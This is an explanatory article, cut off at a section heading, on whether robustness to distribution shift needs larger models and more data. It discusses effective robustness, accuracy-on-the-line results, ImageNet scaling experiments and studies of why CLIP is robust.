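# Does robustness to distribution shift require larger models and more training data?

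## What distribution shift is and how robustness to it is measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, which a training procedure sets using examples. The trained network is then used on new inputs, for instance to label photographs, continue a text or estimate the properties of a material. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it is used on. Networks usually do worse under such a shift, sometimes by a few percentage points and sometimes so much that they do no better than guessing. Robustness to distribution shift can mean either losing little accuracy or still having high accuracy after the loss, and much of the disagreement about robustness comes from confusing the two.

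The usual way to improve robustness is to train larger networks on more data, which often reduces errors on unfamiliar inputs as well as on familiar ones. But larger networks cost more to train and run, and in some tasks the extra size or data brings no improvement or makes the errors worse. So it matters whether robustness can be achieved in other ways.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a simple example of distribution shift, in which a vision model learns from daytime pictures and is then used at night. What counts as a pedestrian stays the same, but the pictures' brightness and contrast change.

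### Changed inputs, changed frequencies, changed labels

Statisticians classify distribution shifts by which probabilities differ between the training data (p) and the data in use (q). The joint probability of an input x and its correct label y factors as either p(x)·p(y|x) or p(y)·p(x|y). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines the main kinds of shift as cases where one factor changes while the other factor in the same product stays fixed.

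In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, q(x) ≠ p(x), but the distribution of labels for a given input stays the same, q(y|x) = p(y|x). The standard example is a shift from daytime to nighttime pictures.

In a label shift, also called prior probability shift, the frequencies of the labels change, q(y) ≠ p(y), but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. Suppose a network flags 90% of sick patients from their scans and clears 90% of healthy ones. Nine in ten of its alarms are correct in a clinic where half the patients are sick, but only one in twelve is correct in a screening programme where one person in a hundred is sick. Overall accuracy is 90% in both places, so it does not reveal this failure.

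In a concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the correct answer changes, so q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x). For example, the same income can count as high in one country and ordinary in another.

The effect of more data depends on the type of shift. A larger and more varied collection of street scenes will probably include some night pictures, which directly reduces the covariate shift. If the new label frequencies are known, simple arithmetic on the network's outputs can correct for a pure label shift without extra parameters. More old data cannot fix a concept shift, because the old labels are now wrong and training on more of them would only make the network fit the wrong answer better.

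In practice, distribution shifts tend to be mixtures of different types. One common mixture involves a spurious correlation, in which a cue predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives a familiar example. If the cows in the training pictures stand on grass and the camels on sand, a network can score well by using the ground to tell them apart.

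Researchers call test data in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different one. OOD therefore describes a relation between two datasets, so an unaltered test set can stop being OOD when the training data change. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that this has happened to an older test of blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded photographs. Blur and compression artefacts are rare in a curated training set but common in LAION, a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web. A model trained on LAION may therefore do well on blurred pictures because it can handle unfamiliar images, or just because it saw blur in training. Li and colleagues built a new test set with six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other small pictures. On a standard measure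 of distance between image collections, the new test set is about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for the old one.

### Natural shifts, corruptions and attacks

A second way to sort shifts is by where they come from. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift natural when the test consists of unmodified images collected in a different way, and synthetic when someone altered existing images to test robustness. It counts deliberate attacks as synthetic shifts, but attacks behave differently enough from blur and noise that they should have a separate name.

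The difference is one between an average and a worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took test photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled images, and applied 15 kinds of corruption (noise, blur, fog, pixelation and so on) at five severities each. A model's corruption robustness is its accuracy averaged over corruptions c:

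average over c of P( f(c(x)) = y )

Adversarial robustness, in their notation, is the lowest accuracy that any small change δ can produce, where "small" means below a fixed budget b:

minimum over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

An attacker knows which network they are targeting and picks the change that hurts it most. Common corruptions such as fog are not chosen this way, so a network can perform well on average across all of them and still fail on a tiny, carefully chosen change.

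Neither kind of synthetic robustness predicts robustness to natural shifts well. Taori and colleagues studied models that had special robustness training or extra training data. After adjusting for ordinary accuracy, they measured how closely robustness on synthetic tests correlated with robustness on a new set of ImageNet-style photographs. The correlation was weak for corruptions (0.24) and near zero for attacks (−0.05). The corruption figure uses an average over many corruptions, and some individual corruptions predicted natural robustness better than others. Still, a result about attacks is not evidence about new hospitals or new cameras until someone tests it there.

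### Model size, data size and compute

"Scale" covers three quantities. Model size, N, is the number of parameters. Data size, D, is the number of training examples, or the number of tokens (words or word fragments) for language models. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) needed to train or run the model.

For the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, a short formula ties the three together:

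C ≈ 6 × N × D

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used this estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth-observation data, derives the factor of 6 by counting the operations for one token in one layer with n weights. The forward pass multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a sum, which takes 2n operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the network, takes 2n operations to calculate how the error depends on the layer's inputs and another 2n to calculate how it depends on the weights. The total is 6n per token, and summing over layers and tokens gives 6ND.

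The European Commission (2025) uses the same rule to help developers work out which legal duties apply to them. The annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* includes the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, for which the rule gives 6 × 3.8×10⁹ × 3.3×10¹², or about 7.5×10²² operations.

The rule is an approximation. If training passes over the data several times, every pass counts. In a mixture-of-experts model, where each token goes through only part of the network, Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide counts only the active part. Very long inputs add computation that the formula leaves out. Studies also define N differently. According to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Kaplan and colleagues excluded the parameters that turn tokens into vectors, while the later Chinchilla study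 included them.

Using a larger model to improve robustness affects both training and inference. At a fixed training compute budget, doubling the parameters halves the number of tokens the model can be trained on. Running a trained model with N parameters takes only the forward pass, about 2N operations per token, so a model ten times larger needs about ten times as much compute for every token it processes.

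Kaplan and colleagues fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss (a measure of its prediction error) from the number of parameters (N), the number of training tokens (D) or the training compute (C). With plenty of data, doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. With a large enough model, their exponent for data implies that doubling the tokens multiplies the loss by about 0.94. The gains are steady but small, and the fits describe text from the same source as the training data, so they do not by themselves show how loss changes under distribution shift.

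### Why the drop in accuracy is a poor measure

Robustness can be measured as the drop in accuracy from in-distribution to out-of-distribution data, with a smaller drop counting as more robust, but bad models do well on this measure. A model that guesses at random, for example, loses no accuracy under any shift. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for software that predicts how traffic will move, notes that a weak predictor may degrade little "because it had little to lose", and therefore scores stability under shift separately from quality.

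Ranking models by out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy alone can mistake better general accuracy for robustness. Taori and colleagues give an example with two models. The first drops from 80% accuracy on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and the second drops from 90% to 76%. The second model scores one point higher on the shifted test, although it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5. Its lead may come entirely from being a better classifier in general.

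Separating the two requires knowing how much OOD accuracy a given ID accuracy normally brings. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. On many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and tested on a later replica of that dataset, the line explained 99.7% of the variance. Changing the model's size, the length of training or the amount of training data only moved a model along the line.

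The line is straight only after accuracy is rescaled. Accuracy cannot go above 100%, so equal gains are not equally hard. Going from 50% to 51% removes one error in fifty, while going from 98% to 99% removes half of them. The logit transform, logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a)), accounts for this by stretching the ends of the scale. The probit transform, the inverse of the cumulative normal curve, has nearly the same effect, and papers use either. On two of the shifts in *Accuracy on the Line*, either transform raised the R² of the fit from 0.98 on the raw percentages to 1.0.

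*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) offers a toy model of why classifiers' accuracies on two test sets might fall on a line. The model gives each classifier a skill s and each image a difficulty d, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − d), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the average accuracy is Φ((s − μ) / √(1 + σ²)), and its probit is a linear function of s. The same holds for a second, harder test set with a different μ and σ, so the probits of the two accuracies are linear functions of each other. This result assumes that one number, skill, governs both tests. If the shifted test also depends on an ability that the ID test does not measure, there is no reason to expect a line.

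### Effective robustness

Effective robustness is a model's height above that line. Fit the line to a baseline set of models that had no special robustness training, use it to predict OOD accuracy from ID accuracy, and subtract:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − logit⁻¹( w × logit(ID accuracy) + b )

Here w and b are the slope and intercept of the fitted line, and logit⁻¹ turns the result back into an accuracy. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) gives the formula in this form, and *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) uses the same definition with probits instead of logits.

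As a hypothetical example, suppose the baseline models follow logit(OOD) = 0.9 × logit(ID) − 0.6. A model with 80% ID accuracy has a logit of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. Multiplying by 0.9 and subtracting 0.6 gives 0.648, which corresponds to a predicted OOD accuracy of 65.6%. If the model reaches 70% on the shifted data, its effective robustness is 4.4 percentage points.

A larger model with 88% ID accuracy and 76.7% OOD accuracy has an ID logit of 1.992. At that value the line gives an OOD logit of 1.193, which is 76.7% accuracy. The larger model beats the smaller one by 6.7 points on the shifted data, but its effective robustness is zero because its OOD accuracy equals the line's prediction.

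A study that reports OOD accuracy will conclude that size helped, while a study that reports effective robustness for the same two models will conclude that it didn't. Neither is wrong, because they measure different things. The OOD accuracy of 76.7% is generally the better guide for someone choosing which model to deploy, while the effective robustness of zero is the relevant result for someone asking whether size improves robustness beyond making a better classifier.

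A training method can raise a model's effective robustness by lowering its ID accuracy more than its OOD accuracy, which leaves the model less accurate on both. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that the method produces, and want both measures to be positive.

The result also depends on which test counts as ID. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on captioned photographs from the YFCC collection. The YFCC models mostly looked more robust when ImageNet accuracy was on the horizontal axis, but the ImageNet models did when YFCC accuracy was used instead. Shi and colleagues therefore predict OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies, fitting a plane instead of a line, and most of the apparent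 advantage shrinks. Any claim that a model with different training data is "above the line" needs this check.

Miller and colleagues found no line relating ID to OOD accuracy for tumour detection in tissue from a new hospital, where models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% OOD. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant input features can even reverse the slope, so that models with better ID accuracy do worse under the shift. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many popular benchmarks show a line because their test sets lack the harmful changes in spurious cues that they are supposed to test. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious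 Correlations* that a neat line can be an artefact of pooling different kinds of OOD examples. If they are right, the line depends partly on which tests people have chosen to build, and it is a weak basis for expecting better ID accuracy to carry over to an untested shift.

### Four claims about scale

"Robustness requires scale" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

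The weakest claim is that, other things equal, a larger model or a larger training set improves performance on shifted data. A controlled comparison can support this claim for the task studied and for whichever of the two measures was used.

The claim that scale is necessary is much stronger, because it means that no small model, and no model trained on little data, can reach a given level of robustness. Finding many large models that succeed does not prove this, since a single small model that reached the same level would refute it. Proving it requires a mathematical argument, and the conclusion holds only under that argument's assumptions. One example is the theorem that a network needs many parameters to fit noisy data with a small Lipschitz constant (the largest rate at which its output can change as its input changes).

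Scale is sufficient for robustness if enough parameters and data will make a model robust without any other intervention. In the Stanford HAI article, Olawale Salaudeen sees a tendency in the field to assume something close to this, that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. Large models that still fail under a shift are evidence against sufficiency, as are tasks where more data makes the errors worse.

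Scale may be the cheapest way to achieve robustness, even if it is not the only way. Miller and colleagues left this open, writing that raising ID accuracy may not be the only way, or the best way, to raise OOD accuracy. The answer depends not only on accuracy but also on the 6ND operations of training, the 2N operations for every token afterwards, and the price of collecting and labelling data. Given the same results, a laboratory that runs its model a few thousand times a year could sensibly choose a different model from a company that runs one all day for millions of users.

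## ImageNet classifiers tested on new photographs

Much of the early evidence on scale and natural shifts comes from networks trained on ImageNet, whose standard training set has 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. By 2020 researchers had released hundreds of these networks, which differed in size, design and training data. Taori and colleagues tested 204 of them under 213 conditions, including seven natural shifts. The collection included 78 standard networks, 86 that used techniques meant to make them robust, and 30 trained on much more data than the standard set.

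### More data helped some of the time

Four of the natural shifts used new pictures of familiar kinds of objects. ImageNetV2 repeated the procedure used to collect ImageNet's original test photographs. ObjectNet showed objects in odd poses and cluttered scenes, and the other two tests used single frames from videos. ImageNetV2 is the cleanest of these tests because people label its pictures about as accurately as the original ones, so a network's lower accuracy on it is unlikely to be due to the new pictures being harder for everyone.

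All 78 standard networks did worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original ImageNet test set, and their accuracies on the two sets lay almost exactly on a line (r² = 1.00). The fit was also close on ObjectNet and one of the video tests (0.95 each) and looser on the other (0.83). Changing the architecture mostly moved a network along the line. Among networks more accurate than ResNet-50, a common 50-layer baseline, the main ones above the line had been trained on far more data.

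| Network | Extra training data | Effective robustness (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | Part of the full ImageNet collection, with 11,000 classes | +2.1 |
| ResNeXt (several versions) | 1 billion Instagram images | +1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | 300 million images from Google's JFT collection | +1.1 |
| ResNet101 | The same 300 million JFT images | −0.23 |

These gains are small. EfficientNet-L2's accuracy dropped 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 points the line predicts for a network that accurate. Training on hundreds of times more images than the standard training set contains therefore removed about an eighth of the predicted drop.

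The amount of data does not explain the pattern well either. ResNet101 was trained on the same JFT images as EfficientNet-L2, but its accuracy on the new photographs was no higher than the line predicts. The ResNet152 at the top of the table used the smallest of the three extra collections, the full ImageNet collection of about 13 million images. These networks also differ in design and training method, so the table cannot show which property of the data mattered.

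In a more controlled test, Taori and colleagues trained networks on a half, a quarter and so on down to 1/32 of the standard ImageNet images, and separately on subsets with 500, 250 and 125 classes. Networks trained on less data were less accurate, but their effective robustness did not change. With the table, this suggests that adding photographs of the same kind moves a network along the line, while adding photographs of a different kind sometimes moves it above the line. The experiment did not test datasets larger than ImageNet, though. Taori and colleagues point out that extra data might raise effective robustness only once a network is close to its best possible ID accuracy, which their small subsets could not reveal.

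### The choice of test changes the answer

ImageNet-A contains only natural photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Networks weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while for stronger networks, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Much of this large apparent gain in robustness comes from how the photographs were selected, because a picture that one network misclassifies need not be especially hard for a different one.

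Another test scored each network on its worst frame among near-identical neighbours in a video. Adversarially trained networks had high effective robustness on this test, averaging 6.7 points above the line on one of the two video sets. But among versions of ResNet-50, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the worst frames by an average of 8.5 points.

Distorting the training pictures also improved robustness on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. A combination of two such methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, reached 11.2 points of effective robustness with no new photographs, compared with up to 29.1 points for networks with extra training data. The finding that only more varied data helped therefore applies to several natural shifts taken together, not necessarily to each one.

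### Where the line holds and where it breaks

*Accuracy on the Line* extended the comparison to other image tasks. In one, networks trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 were tested on later images from the world region where they did worst. The line explained 98.4% of the variance across 162 models. On CIFAR-10, even networks trained on a random 1% of the data stayed on the line, which agrees with the subset experiment on ImageNet.

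The effect of pretraining on different data depended on the task. Networks pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the usual line when their final task was CIFAR-10 or the satellite pictures. In a wildlife task, where the test photographs came from camera traps in new places, the pretrained networks followed a different line from those trained from scratch. They also fit their line much more closely, with an R² of 0.881 compared with 0.536 for the networks trained from scratch.

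Some of the artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 broke the pattern, most clearly random (Gaussian) noise added to every pixel, even though fog gave an almost perfect line. *Accuracy on the Line* offers a toy theory that helps explain the difference. In a simplified version, pictures in two equally common classes have average features +μ and −μ, and features vary around those averages with covariance Σ. A classifier with weights θ picks the class from the sign of θ·x. If the features follow a normal distribution, then

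ID accuracy = Φ( θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If a shift multiplies all the variation by the same factor, so that Σ becomes γ²Σ, the fraction inside Φ is divided by γ for every classifier. The probit of OOD accuracy is then 1/γ times the probit of ID accuracy, which is a straight line.

Adding independent noise with variance σ² to every feature changes the denominator to √(θᵀΣθ + σ²‖θ‖²), so it now matters which features a classifier uses. Suppose one classifier relies on a feature with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and another on a faint but steady feature with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1. Both get 84% on the original data. After noise with variance 1 is added, the first still gets 76%, but the second gets 54%, which is close to chance. Real networks are not linear classifiers, but the example shows why two networks with equal ID accuracy can react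 very differently to noise.

The tumour-detection dataset, Camelyon17, is a more worrying exception because its shift is a real one, between hospitals that stain and scan tissue differently. OOD accuracy still varied widely after each model was averaged over ten training runs, so random starting values do not fully explain the spread. ImageNet pretraining did not tighten the relation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy. Strong data augmentation (randomly altering the training images) reduced the spread but did not remove it. In a task like this, a network's accuracy on images from familiar hospitals is a poor guide to whether it will work in a new one.

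### Varying the size of the network and the dataset

In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) trained their own networks at chosen sizes, which reduces the differences found when comparing networks trained by other people. They used ResNet-50 and ResNet-101x3, which has about twice as many layers and is three times as wide. The number of weights in a layer grows roughly with the square of its width, so the larger network has well over ten times as many parameters. They pretrained both on between 1 million and 13 million images from the full ImageNet collection, for different lengths of time, then fine-tuned them on standard ImageNet and tested them on a range of shifted datasets.

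Training the larger network on 13 million images for 1.12 million steps, instead of 1 million images for 112,000 steps, cut its out-of-distribution (OOD) error by 20–30%. Replacing ResNet-50 with the larger network cut OOD error by up to 5–20%, depending on the test, the amount of data and the length of training. These reductions are relative, so a 25% reduction would lower an error rate of 60% to 45%.

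The 20–30% figure combines the effects of more data and ten times as many training steps. In other runs that held training length fixed, more data always helped. Training for 1.12 million steps gave lower accuracy than training for 457,000 unless the network had all 13 million images, probably because it was overfitting, or learning details of its training pictures that do not apply elsewhere. This problem was much milder with images from JFT. The benefit of a larger network also generally grew with more data and longer training, so enlarging the network without adding data may bring much less than the reported improvement.

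To see what had improved, Djolonga and colleagues made about 611,000 pictures by pasting 614 cut-out objects onto 867 backgrounds and varying each object's size, position and rotation. With more pretraining data, accuracy became more even across positions, angles and sizes. In the size test, it rose most for small objects that covered 10–20% of the picture. The larger network's accuracy was also more even than the smaller one's. This is direct evidence that more data and a larger network helped with some changes that might occur in use.

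It is less clear how much of this counts as effective robustness, because a model's accuracy can rise more on shifted data than on familiar data while the model stays on the line. Djolonga and colleagues say that scale improved OOD performance disproportionately, while ImageNet accuracy rose only marginally. On the hypothetical line used earlier, logit(OOD) = 0.9 × logit(ID) − 0.6, raising ID accuracy from 80% to 82% raises OOD accuracy by 2.6 points with no effective robustness.

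Djolonga and colleagues also found an improvement that required little or no extra training. Classifiers are usually trained on random crops and tested on central ones, so the same object appears at different sizes in training and testing. Testing at a better resolution raised accuracy significantly on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet for most networks, and brief extra training with the test-time cropping often raised it further. Higher resolution requires more computation, however, and the researchers chose the best resolution using the shifted test itself, which a user could not do in advance. Still, some of the apparent need for a better network came from preparing the pictures differently for training and testing.

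In these experiments, larger networks and more training data helped, but even the large networks trained on the most data did substantially worse on photographs from a shifted distribution.

### Size with accuracy held fixed

These results don't settle whether size contributes anything beyond higher in-distribution accuracy. A newer benchmark, *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025), gives some evidence, though from generated images instead of photographs. It tests more than 40 classifiers on ImageNet objects under 14 style and weather shifts, each at five strengths. A small add-on to the image generator, trained separately for each class and shift, controls the strength, so the same scene can go from light snow to deep snow.

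Adding more snow to a generated picture can destroy the object in it, so a classifier's failure to recognize the object is not an error. Dünkel and colleagues filtered out such pictures automatically. Judged against human labels, their filter removed 88% of the ruined pictures and wrongly discarded 12% of the good ones, while an earlier method wrongly discarded 36%. The good pictures that a filter discards tend to be the hard ones, so losing them makes every classifier look more robust.

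The ranking of classifiers by robustness changed with the type and strength of the shift. Networks pretrained without labels were more robust than networks pretrained with labels on a larger dataset. As with the JFT networks, more data did not guarantee greater robustness.

The benchmark includes several sizes of DeiT3, a family of image transformers. Larger DeiT3 models lost less accuracy under the shifts. But after controlling for in-distribution accuracy, larger size was associated with lower out-of-distribution accuracy (partial correlation −0.358).

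A partial correlation measures how two quantities vary together once a third is accounted for. One way to calculate it is to predict both size and OOD accuracy from ID accuracy with straight lines, and then correlate what the predictions miss. The same number comes from the three ordinary correlations. With x for size, y for OOD accuracy and z for ID accuracy,

partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

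If size had a correlation of 0.6 with OOD accuracy and 0.7 with ID accuracy, and the two accuracies had a correlation of 0.95, the numerator would be 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.95 = −0.065, the denominator would be 0.223, and the partial correlation would be about −0.29. Larger models in this example do better on shifted data, but the partial correlation is negative because they do slightly less well than their ID accuracy would predict. Effective robustness measures roughly the part of OOD accuracy that ID accuracy doesn't predict. A value of −0.358 therefore suggests that larger models sat somewhat lower relative to the line, though they could still have had higher OOD accuracy.

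It does not show that enlarging a network makes it less robust. Enlarging a network usually raises its ID accuracy, and the calculation removes any benefit that comes from that increase. It then compares large and small networks with the same ID accuracy, and such pairs are unusual. The small network may have had better training, or the large one may be an older design, and either could explain the difference in OOD accuracy even if size had no effect.

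The correlation is also modest. Its square is 0.13, so size accounts for about 13% of the variation in OOD accuracy that ID accuracy leaves unexplained. If it came from 40 unrelated classifiers, a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −0.60 to −0.05. The real uncertainty is larger because the classifiers share designs and training data, and a handful of DeiT3 sizes alone could not establish a correlation this weak. I would conclude only that the benchmark does not support the idea that more parameters make a classifier more robust than its ID accuracy predicts.

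### Recognising objects by their outline

A shift can also remove the features that a network relies on. In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a comparison of people with more than 200 networks in *iScience*. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur with no outline, or filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept the inner details but destroyed the overall shape. The networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone.

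The 200 networks varied widely in design and training, so the result is evidence that none of those combinations was enough for human-level recognition of silhouettes. It does not show that scale is useless here, because the largest networks could have come much closer to human performance than the smallest while still falling short. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, reports that the paper attributes the failure to the networks' visual strategy instead of a lack of data or scale, but Voss gives no scores by network size or training set, which would help show whether either narrowed the gap.

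*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) tested people and five leading networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. When the pictures had an outline but no shading to suggest depth, the networks identified the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. People identified the shape in 87% of trials when asked for the shape, and the texture in 56% when asked for the texture. The networks received no such instruction, which makes the comparison uneven. But even counting either answer as correct, the networks succeeded in about 61% of trials, well below the human score for shape.

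In one experiment in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026), recent image transformers and CoCa, a model trained on captioned pictures, matched or exceeded human accuracy and beat older convolutional networks. The newer models differ from the older ones in design and training data as well as size, so their higher accuracy cannot be attributed to size alone.

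## CLIP and the role of web-scale image data

In 2021 OpenAI introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. CLIP lost much less accuracy on unfamiliar photographs than ImageNet classifiers did. This looked like strong evidence that robustness comes from scale, because CLIP's training set was about 300 times as large as ImageNet's, but CLIP also used different kinds of pictures, captions instead of labels, and a different training objective. Later experiments varied these factors separately to find out which of them made CLIP robust.

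### How CLIP learns and classifies

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained two networks together. The image network turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and the text network turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training uses batches of N = 32,768 pictures with their captions. For every picture i and caption j in a batch, the model calculates a score sᵢⱼ, which is the cosine similarity of the two vectors multiplied by a learned scale factor. Training adjusts both networks to reduce

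loss = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ]

The first logarithm compares a picture's own caption with all the captions in the batch, and the second compares a caption's own picture with all the pictures. Researchers call this a contrastive loss, and it is small when matching pairs score much higher than mismatched ones.

Once trained, CLIP can sort pictures into classes without labelled examples of those classes, which is called zero-shot classification. The user puts each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose phrase is most similar to the picture. For example, if a picture has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with the dog phrase and 0.25 with the cat phrase, a scale factor of 100 turns these into scores of 30 and 25. CLIP then gives "dog" a probability e⁵ (about 148) times that of "cat". Using "a photo of a"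 instead of the bare class name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging 80 phrasings added another 3.5.

### The 2021 results

The table compares the best CLIP model with EfficientNet-L2, one of the few ImageNet classifiers that had been slightly above the line. The last column shows results for a simple classifier that Radford and colleagues fitted to CLIP's image vectors using ImageNet's labelled training set. ImageNet-Sketch consists of black-and-white sketches of ImageNet classes.

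| Test set | EfficientNet-L2 (%) | Zero-shot CLIP (%) | CLIP adapted to ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 88.3 | 76.2 | 85.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 80.2 | 70.1 | 75.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 84.9 | 77.2 | 75.3 |
| ObjectNet | 68.5 | 72.3 | 66.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 47.6 | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 74.7 | 88.9 | 84.2 |

Zero-shot CLIP was 12 points less accurate than EfficientNet-L2 on ImageNet but 13 points more accurate on sketches and 14 points more on the renditions in ImageNet-R. Across seven natural shifts, CLIP models shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted data by up to 75%.

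Some of this lead comes from CLIP's flexible labels, not from better vision. One video test has the class "person", which ImageNet lacks, so an ImageNet classifier is marked correct if it answers "baseball player", "bridegroom" or "scuba diver". CLIP can use the word "person". Using each test's own class names raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly through large gains on a few tests. On ObjectNet it raised accuracy by only 2.3 points.

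CLIP's robustness also had limits. Zero-shot CLIP did poorly on satellite images, tumour detection in lymph-node tissue and counting objects. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that, outside natural shifts, CLIP was generally no more robust than the corresponding standard models.

### Separating the possible causes

Radford and colleagues had already found that the size and design of the image network did not affect CLIP's effective robustness, although larger models were more accurate. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examines five other possible causes of this robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the phrases used for classification and the contrastive objective.

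To isolate the effect of captions, researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one model on the photographs and their captions, using CLIP's training method, and another on the same photographs with ordinary labels. Both models stayed close to the usual ImageNet line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the captioned model with the text network from OpenAI's CLIP made it more accurate but did not raise its effective robustness.

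Fang and colleagues then tried the reverse, keeping the web pictures and removing most of the language. A CLIP model trained on 14.8 million captioned pictures from YFCC scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted sets. They compared it with a network that first learned from the YFCC pictures alone, by matching altered copies of the same picture. They then trained it on the 1.7 million pictures whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name, using that name as the label. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, and its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

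The other two candidates, prompts and contrastive training, did not explain CLIP's robustness either. In more than a hundred experiments with different prompts, any gain in effective robustness came from lower ImageNet accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Networks trained with contrastive objectives on ImageNet alone had little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the main cause was the kind of images CLIP was trained on.

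Their case against the number of images as the explanation is weaker, because it rests on the earlier experiments with random subsets of datasets such as ImageNet, which used far fewer than 400 million images. Shi and colleagues found that measuring effective robustness against ImageNet accuracy favours models trained on YFCC, so part of YFCC's advantage may come from the measure.

In *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) found a larger role for the training objective and caption filtering. They trained ordinary classifiers on web images, using class names found in the captions as labels. On two web collections, these classifiers were sometimes more robust than contrastive models trained on the same data, but on YFCC they were always less robust.

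Filtering had a large effect even with the contrastive objective. A model trained on 2 million random YFCC pictures scored 11.9% on ImageNet and 5.4% on the shifted sets. Training on 2.2 million pictures whose captions strictly matched a class name instead raised ImageNet accuracy to 16.7% and doubled accuracy on the shifted sets to 10.8%. These models are far too inaccurate to use, and Feuer and colleagues warn that trends among weak models may not hold for strong ones. The same warning applies to the YFCC models of Fang and colleagues.

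Web image collections also differ from one another. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) compared six of them and found that the benefit of each varied substantially between shifts. Radford and colleagues had seen something similar when they trained the same network on YFCC and on an equal number of images from CLIP's training set. Average zero-shot accuracy was almost the same (29.6% and 30.0%), but the YFCC model scored 49% on a flower test, where the other model scored 22%, and 4% on a car test, where the other scored 11%. The YFCC model probably did better on flowers because photographers who share their work online take more pictures of them.

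### Removing pictures that resemble the test

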